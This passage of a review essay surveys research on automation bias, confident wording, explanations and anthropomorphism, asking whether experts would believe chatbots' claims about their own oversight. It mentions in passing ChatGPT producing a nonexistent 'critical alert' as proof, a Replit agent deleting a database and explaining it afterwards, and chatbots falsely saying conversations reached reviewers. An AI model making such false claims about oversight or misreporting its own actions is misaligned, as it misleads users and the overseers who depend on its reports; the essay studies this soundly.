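The citations may not have caused the difference. The physicians judged for themselves what each passage supported, after seeing CORA's answer, so supportive citations weren't assigned at random. A physician who was already unsure might have found a passage more convincing and also been more willing to switch. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, and those probably come with more plausible passages. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge support separately from correctness and repeated the instruction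 above every rating, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations independently.

Some evidence suggests that the mere presence of citations can raise trust. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts reported more trust in a language model's answers when the answers had citations, even randomly chosen ones. That experiment measured reported trust, however, whereas the dermatologists had to decide whether to abandon an answer.

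The physicians also had good reason to consider citations. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought a citation supported CORA's answer, the answer was correct 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they thought none did. Among the disagreements in the table where a citation seemed supportive and only one side was right, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times, so switching to CORA's answer every time would have corrected far more answers than it made wrong.

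So most of the 15 physicians' decisions in the bottom left of the table were probably sensible applications of a rule that usually works. This makes the error harder to correct through training, because a physician told to disregard citations would lose a useful signal. Chanda and colleagues suspect that the problem is passages on the right topic, such as the right disease or drug, that lack the fact needed to answer the question.

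The format of an answer may also affect how often experts follow wrong advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians followed a model's wrong radiology diagnoses in 25% to 31% of cases when they received its standard output. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong top choice in 63% to 80% of cases. A list may look more thorough, or the reasonable alternatives may make a wrong first entry seem more credible.

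### Physicians who had studied AI

Most of these participants knew medicine, but few would have known much about language models. The physicians in a trial in Pakistan came closer to technical expertise, because all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o with deliberate errors in three of six written cases, and the other half to receive unaltered recommendations. All of them could also use conventional resources, and consulting the model was optional.

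Physicians offered the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered sound ones. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the second. After statistical adjustment, the gap in leading diagnoses was 18.3 percentage points. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases would be about 37 points if the other three were unaffected. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model, so the loss could be larger among those who read a wrong recommendation.

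Because the physicians were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that wrong advice worsened the performance of physicians who had learned about AI. The trial doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant took it. The comparison group received good advice rather than none, so part of the gap reflects the benefit of that advice. An engineer who has spent a career building these systems might also reasonably say that she would have done better than physicians who took a 20-hour course, and the trial can't show whether she is right.

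### When the evidence was on the screen

Perhaps experts follow wrong advice because they see no evidence against it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 people who said they worked as doctors, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease called Lyndsay syndrome. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, and the recoveries were evidence of that.

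The drug was moderately effective in one experiment, where 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it, whatever label the AI had given them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the correct effectiveness rating was therefore 50 for both groups. The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group, which was too high, and at 51 for the second, which was almost exactly right.

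In the other experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect and the correct rating was zero for both groups. The doctors still rated it at 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others. An earlier study by the same team found a similar pattern among internet users with no medical training.

The doctors' own decisions kept them from seeing some of the evidence. A doctor who believed the label and treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would have had only three untreated patients to show how many recover without treatment. Similarly, a chatbot user who believes that a conversation has already gone to the company's staff has less reason to write to them, which is one of the few ways to discover that it hasn't. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated about 11 of the "low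 sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated, enough to notice that the two groups recovered about equally often.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge a more charitable reading. The disease was imaginary, so the doctors' medical knowledge was of no use, and medicine trains people to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody had told them whether the AI was validated or experimental. Deferring to it at the start was reasonable. Their final ratings are harder to defend, since by then they had seen 60 outcomes. (The doctors' professional status also rests on their own word and a recruitment platform's filter.)

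The researchers asked the doctors how reliable the AI was only in the first experiment, and the answers didn't significantly predict how the doctors treated the patients. This resembles the case of the students who followed an aid they underrated. If the same is true of chatbots, an engineer's statement that she doesn't trust a model would be a poor predictor of how she uses its output.

### Reasons to think the experiments exaggerate

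People in an experiment may follow wrong advice because they have little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't, and looked for differences between them.

Five of the studies that found automation bias asked crowd workers from Amazon's online labour market to make unfamiliar judgments, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly. Two studies used participants with relevant knowledge but gave them work outside their normal job, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three gave domain experts tasks like their real ones and found much weaker evidence of the bias. (These groups add up to ten, so the survey seems to have counted a study twice.) All four studies that found no automation bias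 also gave domain experts realistic tasks.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that motivation explains much of the difference. That is plausible, and a reason not to use crowd-worker results to predict how a senior engineer would behave. But experts doing familiar work also know more than crowd workers and are better able to check an answer. Thirteen studies aren't enough to separate these causes. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment are also a serious counterexample, since reading mammograms is a real task for them and they still showed severe bias, although no patient's health depended on the result.

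The timing of the advice probably matters too. The survey notes that people rely more on an AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. The dermatologists answered first and resisted most of CORA's errors, while the doctors treating Lyndsay syndrome saw the AI's label before deciding. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a reviewer has read the conversation often hasn't already formed an answer.

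Experts can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice, perhaps because they have learned to distrust the system. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied the diagnosis of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct initial decision even when the AI agreed with it, but the difference was only just statistically significant. The dermatology trial's counts include six such reversals.

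On balance, expertise seems to reduce automation bias. The mammogram, pathology and residents' studies all suggest this, and the survey gives some support. The size of the reduction varies widely, and when researchers gave very experienced people wrong advice, some still followed it.

### What a user can check

Most participants in these trials were domain experts rather than technical experts. An experiment with analysts using a coding agent is closer to software work. None of the trials described here asked participants to judge a claim about a router, a log or a review queue.

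Every participant had something to check, such as a gauge, a slide or a record of recoveries, but a user can't inspect a chatbot's backend. This difference is a bigger obstacle to applying the results.

This could make belief in false self-reports more common than the trials suggest. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that difficulty of verification can produce automation bias even when people have only one task. But an engineer who knows she can't check a claim might discount it for that reason, which doesn't apply to a radiologist who can look at the mammogram. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

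Experience may also not help engineers the way it helps radiologists. A very experienced radiologist can resist a wrong suggestion because she sees things in the image that a beginner misses. An engineer relies mainly on knowing to ask whether the model had any way to get the information. That is a different skill, and the mammogram results don't show how well it works.

Relative self-reliance can still be a useful measure here if the researchers control the backend and know whether a conversation was flagged. They could ask engineers to estimate the chance that it was, show them the model's claim, and then ask again. An engineer who started with a sensibly low estimate and kept it after the model said "yes" without any basis would be relying on herself appropriately, even though she had checked nothing.

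The effect of citations would be the most worrying of these results if it carried over. The "critical alert" that ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks as proof served much the same purpose as a reference. The passages that CORA cited were real, so a physician could read one closely and notice that it named the right disease without settling the question, but Brooks could not have discovered through close reading alone that the alert didn't exist.

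## Experiments on confident wording, numbers and explanations

The dermatologists who abandoned correct answers mostly did so when a citation seemed to support the wrong one. Confident wording, precise numbers, long replies and explanations can also signal authority. Researchers can measure how much one of these cues affects belief by adding it to both true and false statements.

Suppose people believe 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5 on the scale Ferrara used for models. Then someone adds an invented reference number to every claim, and people believe 77% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. The d′ is still about 0.5, so people have become more likely to believe both kinds of claim but no better at telling them apart. Psychologists call this a change in *response bias*. If a study counted only the true claims people believed, this change would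 look like an improvement.

### Confident wording

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, isolated the effect of wording by leaving out the answer. Participants saw a hard geography question, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. The team recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese, and everyone did half of the task in English.

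On average, people chose to rely on the AI 65.4% of the time when its wording was strongly confident. Rathi and colleagues multiplied this rate by the share of a model's strongly confident answers that were wrong, to estimate how often a confident reply would lead someone to accept an error.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
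| GPT-4o's strongly confident answers were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row was calculated rather than observed. The error rates come from a different set of questions, and a real user sees the whole answer and can reject an absurd one. GPT-4o also dates from 2024. Its strongly confident answers were slightly more accurate than its hedged ones, so relying on confident wording made some sense. For two Llama models, accuracy did not differ significantly with the wording, but users could not have known that from the replies.

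Hedging generally reduced reliance, but less so in Japanese, where the models hedged most. Plain statements with no marker of confidence, such as "This conversation has gone to a reviewer", may be the bigger problem. People rely on them even more than on emphatic statements, according to earlier work that Rathi and colleagues cite.

### Saying "I don't know"

For someone with no access to the review queue, "I don't know" is usually the right response to such a claim. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 online participants, that measured how often people gave that response. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could see advice from a language model that the researchers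 had picked because it almost always got these questions wrong.

The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer when no money was at stake.

| Experiment | How the advice appeared | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Live, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | Prerecorded, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | Prerecorded, on request; people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
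| 3 | Prerecorded, on request | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | Prerecorded, automatically | 35% | 1% |

In the three experiments that included an unpaid and a paid version, people with AI got 9.2% of the unpaid questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Confidence, which only Experiment 2 measured, was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without. In the paid version, where a right answer earned ten cents and a wrong one cost ten cents, AI access still nearly doubled confidence, from 37.7 to 73.5. Payment made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but those with AI still declined at most 8% of questions, compared with 21% to 41% for those without it.

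Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot is usually right has reason to treat its answer as evidence, and so to say "I don't know" less often. The team hasn't tested whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers by as much.

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have missed questions they would have answered correctly on their own. The experiments can't show whether an engineer reading an oversight claim would ask how the model could know.

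### Persuasion by sheer quantity

Longer conversations give a model more ways to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Although the debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and earned bonuses for persuading people, the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further.

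Forty-three debaters received coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, and then came back for a second round. The AI led them by 4.1 points. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead fell to 0.0. The researchers changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

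The slower AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the partner had made things up.

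Confident wording did not explain the AI's lead. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, but also fewer hedges, and its lead remained after adjusting for both. This may not conflict with Rathi's results, because Rathi's participants saw only the opening words, whereas these participants read whole arguments. Wording may matter most when people have little else to judge by, as with a one-line claim about a review queue.

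Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT for proof and received more claims. If the quantity of claims persuades by itself, asking a chatbot to elaborate could strengthen belief without adding evidence. The experiment is only a loose guide to this, because it concerned political opinions and its participants weren't experts. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). Among the participants Hackenburg and colleagues could survey again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

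### Data scientists and their tools

The closest evidence on technical experts concerns *interpretability tools*, software that charts what a model's predictions depend on. Like a self-report, such a chart is an automated account of a model's workings, but the software calculates it from the model itself. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists and machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company use one of two popular tools, then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience.

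The 11 practitioners examined a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they imitated careless handling of missing data by replacing the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38. Four of the 11 noticed something wrong. One of the others said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

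The practitioners found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though any mention of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. They rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. They had the data and could run their own tests on it.

About half of the survey's respondents saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the labels so that the least important factors appeared most important. These respondents were less confident that the underlying model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use as the others did and were no more likely to voice suspicions. Across both groups, about two thirds of respondents thought the model was ready. No more than 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on any of the charts measured.

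Kaur and colleagues found several reasons for this trust. Some participants took the existence of a clear chart as a good sign. Others reasoned that a popular, publicly available tool "must be doing something right", or felt, from past projects, that the performance figures looked good. Some of these shortcuts are sensible. A widely used tool has probably had many of its errors found, but a particular user may still misread its output.

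People with more machine-learning experience read the charts slightly more accurately and were slightly more cautious about putting the model into use. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model was −0.27, so experience accounted for only about 7% of the variation in confidence. The team hadn't planned this analysis in advance. One respondent with two months' experience worried about the unusual jump in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in the mislabelled charts.

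The study may exaggerate the problem, because the ratings had no real consequences and the survey respondents couldn't explore the data for themselves. But a follow-up by Kaur et al. (2024) cites several other studies in which practitioners and ordinary users over-trusted such tools.

Language models can now write a plain-language commentary on charts like these. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding one raised users' ratings of both their own understanding and their trust in the AI. Given how confident Kaur's practitioners were, people's sense that they understand is weak evidence that they do.

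### Faith in unlabelled numbers

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, compared people with and without AI training directly. Ninety-six undergraduates taking an AI course and 83 online workers with no AI knowledge watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots took identical actions and differed only in how they "thought out loud":

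- one gave reasons, such as needing to wait for a gap between the boulders
- one only announced its actions ("I will stand still")
- one displayed a column of unlabelled numbers, most of them with eight decimal places.

The numbers were *Q-values*, a robot's learned estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. The robot takes the action with the highest value. The students had already sat exams on this method, but nobody told them that the numbers were Q-values.

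The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its actions, yet ranked it as more intelligent. Many assumed that the numbers meant an algorithm was at work, and thought they could use the numbers to find faults later, even though they couldn't interpret them at the time. The online workers preferred the announcing robot to the numerical one on everything except intelligence, where they had no clear preference between the robots. Some of them took their confusion as a sign of the robot's ability. "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent," one wrote.

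Ehsan and Riedl (2021), in *Explainability Pitfalls*, present this as a case of an explanation misleading people although nobody intended it to. The students were partly right to trust the numbers, which did come from an algorithm, and a few worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest one. But the students were wrong to infer that this robot was more intelligent than the other two, because all three made decisions in the same way. Q-values also don't show why the robot came to prefer an action, which limits their use for finding faults.

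The study is weaker evidence that training *increases* faith in numbers. Overall, the students' odds of giving the numerical robot a higher rank were about twice the online workers', but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant for intelligence. Participants also had to rank the robots without ties, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

Both groups most liked the robot that gave reasons. Those reasons came from a separate language program that Ehsan and colleagues had trained to produce explanations a person might give for the same action. The robot had chosen its action using the Q-values, the numbers that seemed cryptic, so the favourite explanation was closer to a confabulation than to a report. An engineer who prefers an agent's articulate account of a deleted database to the raw log could be making the same mistake.

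### Explanations that explain nothing

The announcing robot gave no reasons, but the online workers liked that its words matched its movements. Friendliness was the only measure on which they clearly preferred the robot that gave reasons. The students preferred that robot on all five measures, including confidence and intelligence. Their training may have made them more demanding about reasons, even though numbers impressed them.

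Psychologists call an explanation with no real content *placebic*, after a 1978 experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz in which people asked others to let them use a photocopier first. "Because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason when the request was small, but no better than giving no reason when it was large. Ehsan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which placebic explanations increased trust in an AI system. A similar explanation for an oversight claim would be "Your conversation triggered an alert because it met the alert criteria."

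People notice bad explanations but don't always doubt the answer as a result. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) tested AI fact-checks of health claims. People judged plausible explanations more on their merits, but fell back on the system's reputation when the explanation was poor or lacked detail. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), another study of fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). One sceptic explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These are correlations, so people may also have lost trust because they checked.

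A misleading explanation can do more harm than an empty one. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that misleading explanations can also strengthen belief in misinformation.

### When expertise protects

A well-known psychology experiment suggests that enough of the right expertise can stop an authority cue from working. In "The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations" (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were sound and others circular, and half of each kind included an irrelevant remark about the brain.

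Without the remark, people with no relevant training could tell sound explanations from circular ones. Yale Alumni Magazine's *If it sounds like neuroscience it must be true* reports that the remark made circular explanations far more believable but sound ones only slightly more so. It therefore made people much worse at telling the two apart, as well as readier to accept explanations in general. The remark did not affect people with advanced training in cognitive science.

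The experiment also included neuroscience students, one of its two non-expert groups. Both groups were swayed, according to the abstract reproduced in The New Atlantis, so some training was evidently not enough to prevent this. Ehsan's undergraduates were at a similar stage in their own field, so their trust in numbers may not be good evidence about people who have built AI systems for ten years. Kaur's practitioners are better evidence about professionals, and they were clearly susceptible too.

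Later work supports the effect on non-experts but not every detail of the original finding. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) ran four experiments with 385 college students and found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of sound and circular explanations alike. Adding brain scans made no further difference. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* lists other studies that found the basic effect. None of this work strengthens the finding about experts, which still rests mainly on the original experiment.

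The experts could see from the text alone that the brain remark was irrelevant. An engineer can't dismiss an invented alert just by reading it, because the alert would be good evidence if it were real.

### The missing direct test

None of the studies described here gave technical experts a mixture of true and false claims about a model's backend and recorded which ones they believed. Kaur's participants had the right expertise but judged charts. Ehsan's participants judged agents' accounts of their own actions, which is closer to the subject, but these participants were students watching videos of simulated robots.

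A direct test would need both false claims that professional knowledge can refute, such as a chatbot's claim that it is updating its own parameters during the chat, and claims that nobody outside the company can check, such as whether a reviewer has opened the conversation. Researchers could randomly add confident wording, an invented alert number or a long explanation to some claims of each type. If experts rejected the refutable claims regardless of these additions, but believed more of the uncheckable ones when they included an alert number, this would mean that their knowledge protected them only against claims they could use it to check.

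## Experiments and surveys on treating chatbots as persons

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program also stored a few of the user's phrases and reused them later, which gave an impression of memory.

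In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalls that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. When he proposed a way to look through everybody's conversations overnight, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues also took the program seriously, writing in 1966 that a computer system of this kind could handle several hundred patients an hour.

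These stories don't quite show that anyone can mistake a program for a person, though they are often told as proof of it. A person can want privacy while writing a diary without thinking the diary understands. Colby's proposal was about whether such a program would help patients, and it wouldn't need a mind to do that. Weizenbaum had expected knowledge to protect people from this mistake. In his 1966 paper, he wrote that once someone explains a program's inner workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away".

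### Two theories and what they predict for experts

In "Machines and Mindlessness" (2000), Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules to computers. In one, people who had worked with a computer rated it higher when they entered the ratings on that computer than when they used a different one, as if to spare its feelings. The participants were experienced computer users, and afterwards they denied that they would ever treat a computer this way. Nass and Moon concluded that the behaviour was automatic and did not come from ignorance or a sincere belief that computers are people. If so, expertise should change what people say about chatbots more than how they act towards them.

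The politeness result may no longer hold. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment with desktop computers in 2023 and did not find the effect, possibly because people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. But other research does find that people's behaviour differs from their stated beliefs. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review in which users regularly ascribed beliefs and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems had neither. *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, however, cautions that a significant number of chatbot users "may really *mean it*".

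In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory that gives knowledge a larger role. On their account, people understand an unfamiliar thing by starting from what they know best, themselves and other people, and then correcting that first impression if they know something better. They anthropomorphise more when they badly need to explain or predict what the thing will do, and when they lack human company. Experts should therefore anthropomorphise less, because they have another explanation. This protection should weaken when a system behaves unpredictably and the expert urgently wants to know why. Jason Lemkin was in roughly that position when he asked the Replit agent to explain the deleted database.

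### Making a chatbot seem more human

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short message changes what people think a language model is. They randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought such models had each of 40 mental capacities, including having intentions and remembering things.

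The companion video raised ratings of cognitive capacities to 5.00, compared with 4.47 in the other groups, and ratings of emotional capacities to 2.15, compared with 1.62. Ratings of bodily capacities, such as feeling tired, stayed close to the bottom of the scale. A second study, of 604 people nine months later, found the same pattern. Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings.

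A weaker message may have no effect. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) varied whether a news story described the technology in human or computational terms. The wording made no difference to the mental capacities that 529 people ascribed to language models.

In their second study, Chen and colleagues also asked whether people who saw more of a mind in the model relied on it more. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta, whose answers were wrong half the time. Those who had watched the companion video gave the same answer as Theta 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who had watched no video. The difference was not statistically significant.

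This null result is weak evidence against an effect. Across all participants, each extra point on the cognitive scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta. Even if that link were entirely causal, the half-point the video added would raise agreement by only one or two percentage points, too little for a study of this size to detect. The machine video did have one visible effect, which appeared when Theta's answer contradicted itself. People who had watched that video followed the answer 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all the groups.

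Chen and colleagues excluded anyone with a degree or job related to computer science, so their results can't show how developers would react. Developers have also heard the "machine" message many times.

A chatbot's manner can also matter. For their 2026 paper *Chat but Verify*, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 US adults that they were testing a new AI health assistant, but every participant saw a scripted exchange that included false health advice. According to Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, the more conversational of the two versions greeted people, made small talk, displayed its replies letter by letter and recalled details from earlier in the chat.

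People trusted the conversational version more, even when the advice was absurd. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) quotes one false claim, that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The conversational style weakened people's assumption that machines are cold and incapable of human judgment, and that change was linked to greater trust. According to Век, the style didn't make the assistant seem more accurate or objective.

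This is good evidence that a human manner can raise belief in false statements, at least among the general public. It is weaker evidence about apparent memory, because Liao and Sundar made several changes together and nobody can tell how much recalling earlier details contributed. Health claims are also easier to check than claims about oversight.

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) tested wording closer to that of self-reports. They had 2,165 people use a simulated language model that answered either in text alone or in text with speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Adding speech made the model seem more human-like and led people to rate its information as more accurate. The word "I" raised accuracy ratings in only one of the contexts tested. That limited effect is only weak evidence against the idea that people extend first-person authority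 to chatbots, because the answers were about outside facts, not the model itself.

Chatbots may seem conscious because they talk about themselves. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression did more than apparent knowledge to make a chatbot seem conscious. The same cue made a chatbot seem more conscious to some respondents and less conscious to others. People may be unable to report how such cues affect them. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of warm and less warm chatbots, only seven participants mentioned warmth when they wrote about their choices, and four of those held it against the chatbot.

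### Which attributed abilities go with trust

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested whether people who think a chatbot is conscious believe more of what it tells them. The 410 participants, all US adults, rated how conscious they thought ChatGPT was and how far it had each of 20 mental states. They also answered 40 questions about which of two countries has the larger or smaller population. After answering each question, they saw advice supposedly from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice really came from earlier participants and was right about 62% of the time, as often as people were on their own.

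When the advice differed from their own answer, people switched 58% of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT more conscious did not switch more often, and the data gave strong evidence against such a link. People switched more often if they gave ChatGPT higher ratings for what Colombatto and colleagues call *intelligence*, which included memory, knowing and reasoning. Those who gave it higher ratings for *experience*, such as happiness and fear, switched slightly less often. Chen and colleagues' second study partly matches these results, since cognitive ratings predicted reliance on Theta but emotional ratings did not.

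People who thought ChatGPT more conscious did say that they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). Researchers would have concluded that seeing a conscious mind makes people more trusting if they had only asked about trust, and that it doesn't if they had only counted changed answers. This difference in measurement accounts for some of the disagreement in the wider research on anthropomorphism and trust.

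People who think a chatbot knows a lot have an obvious reason to take its advice on populations, whether or not they see it as a person. The result on intelligence is therefore weaker support than it first appears for the idea that people believe self-reports because they credit the model with memory and self-knowledge. "Memory" is also ambiguous. It can mean only that a product stores facts from past conversations, so a high rating could come from someone who has simply read the list of features. None of the 20 ratings separated remembering what a user typed from knowing what the backend did with it, and belief in a chatbot's claims about oversight depends on crediting it with the second ability.

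### Surveys by use and knowledge

In July 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked US adults about ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience. About two thirds attributed at least some to it, they reported in a 2024 paper. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that frequent users were more likely to do so, so familiarity alone evidently doesn't dispel the impression that ChatGPT has a mind.

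The two-thirds figure includes people who attributed very little consciousness to the chatbot, because it counts anyone who chose 2 or more on a scale from 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100. When Colombatto and colleagues asked the same question a year later, 57% chose 2 or more, but the median answer was only 6. How often people used chatbots such as ChatGPT no longer predicted their answer, but their use of companion apps such as Replika did. Companion apps may lead people to see minds in chatbots, or people who already see minds there may find the apps more appealing.

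The gap in knowledge between AI researchers and the public is much larger. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 US adults in May 2024. The median estimate of the probability that some AI system already had subjective experience was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. The averages were higher, at 12% and 16%, because a minority in each group gave high probabilities. When the team combined each person's forecasts across the century, the two groups did not differ significantly.

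Researchers differed more clearly from the public on what a machine's performance implies. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. No task on the list got that answer from most researchers. So an AI researcher is less likely to infer an inner life from an impressive conversation, but this doesn't show whether she would also doubt what the chatbot tells her about a log.

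More experienced software developers seem to trust AI less. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. The most experienced developers were the most cautious, with 2.6% highly trusting it and 20% highly distrusting it. The question was about the tools' output, mostly code, which developers can run and test. Years of software experience are also a poor measure of how well someone understands language models.

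Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's knowledge of AI. Across seven studies, people who knew less were generally more eager to use it. They thought AI was less capable and less ethical than knowledgeable people did, but they were more inclined to see it as magical, which fits Weizenbaum's remark about explanation. All 36 insurance executives the team surveyed said they would aim AI products at people who know more about AI.

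The pattern appeared for tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as judging how funny a joke is. For other tasks, such as computations, more knowledgeable people were keener to use AI. If belief in self-reports worked the same way, expertise would help people most in assessing "I panicked" and least in assessing "I have logged this conversation", which sounds like routine work for a computer. This is speculative, because wanting to use a tool is different from believing its statements.

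Other research links knowledge of AI to overconfidence. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems using ChatGPT. Participants overestimated their scores by about four points, and those who rated their own AI literacy higher judged their performance less accurately.

These findings conflict only if use, experience, tested knowledge and self-rated knowledge are all the same thing, and if the outcomes are too.

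| People compared | How they differed | What they were judging | Result for the group with more use or knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2023 | How often they used AI tools | Whether ChatGPT is conscious | More attribution of consciousness |
| US adults, 2024 | How often they used chatbots | Whether ChatGPT is conscious | No clear difference |
| AI researchers and US adults | Research publications | Whether any current AI has experience | Lower median probability |
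| Developers | Years of experience | Accuracy of AI tools | Less trust |
| Students, online participants and whole countries | Mostly tested knowledge of AI | Whether to use AI | Less keen, except for tasks that don't seem human |
| People solving logic problems | Self-rated AI literacy | Their own scores | Less accurate self-assessment |

An experienced engineer could fit most of these rows at once. She could use chatbots daily, think them very unlikely to be conscious, distrust their code, and still overestimate how well she worked with their help. None of the rows shows whether she would believe a claim about a review queue.

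### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

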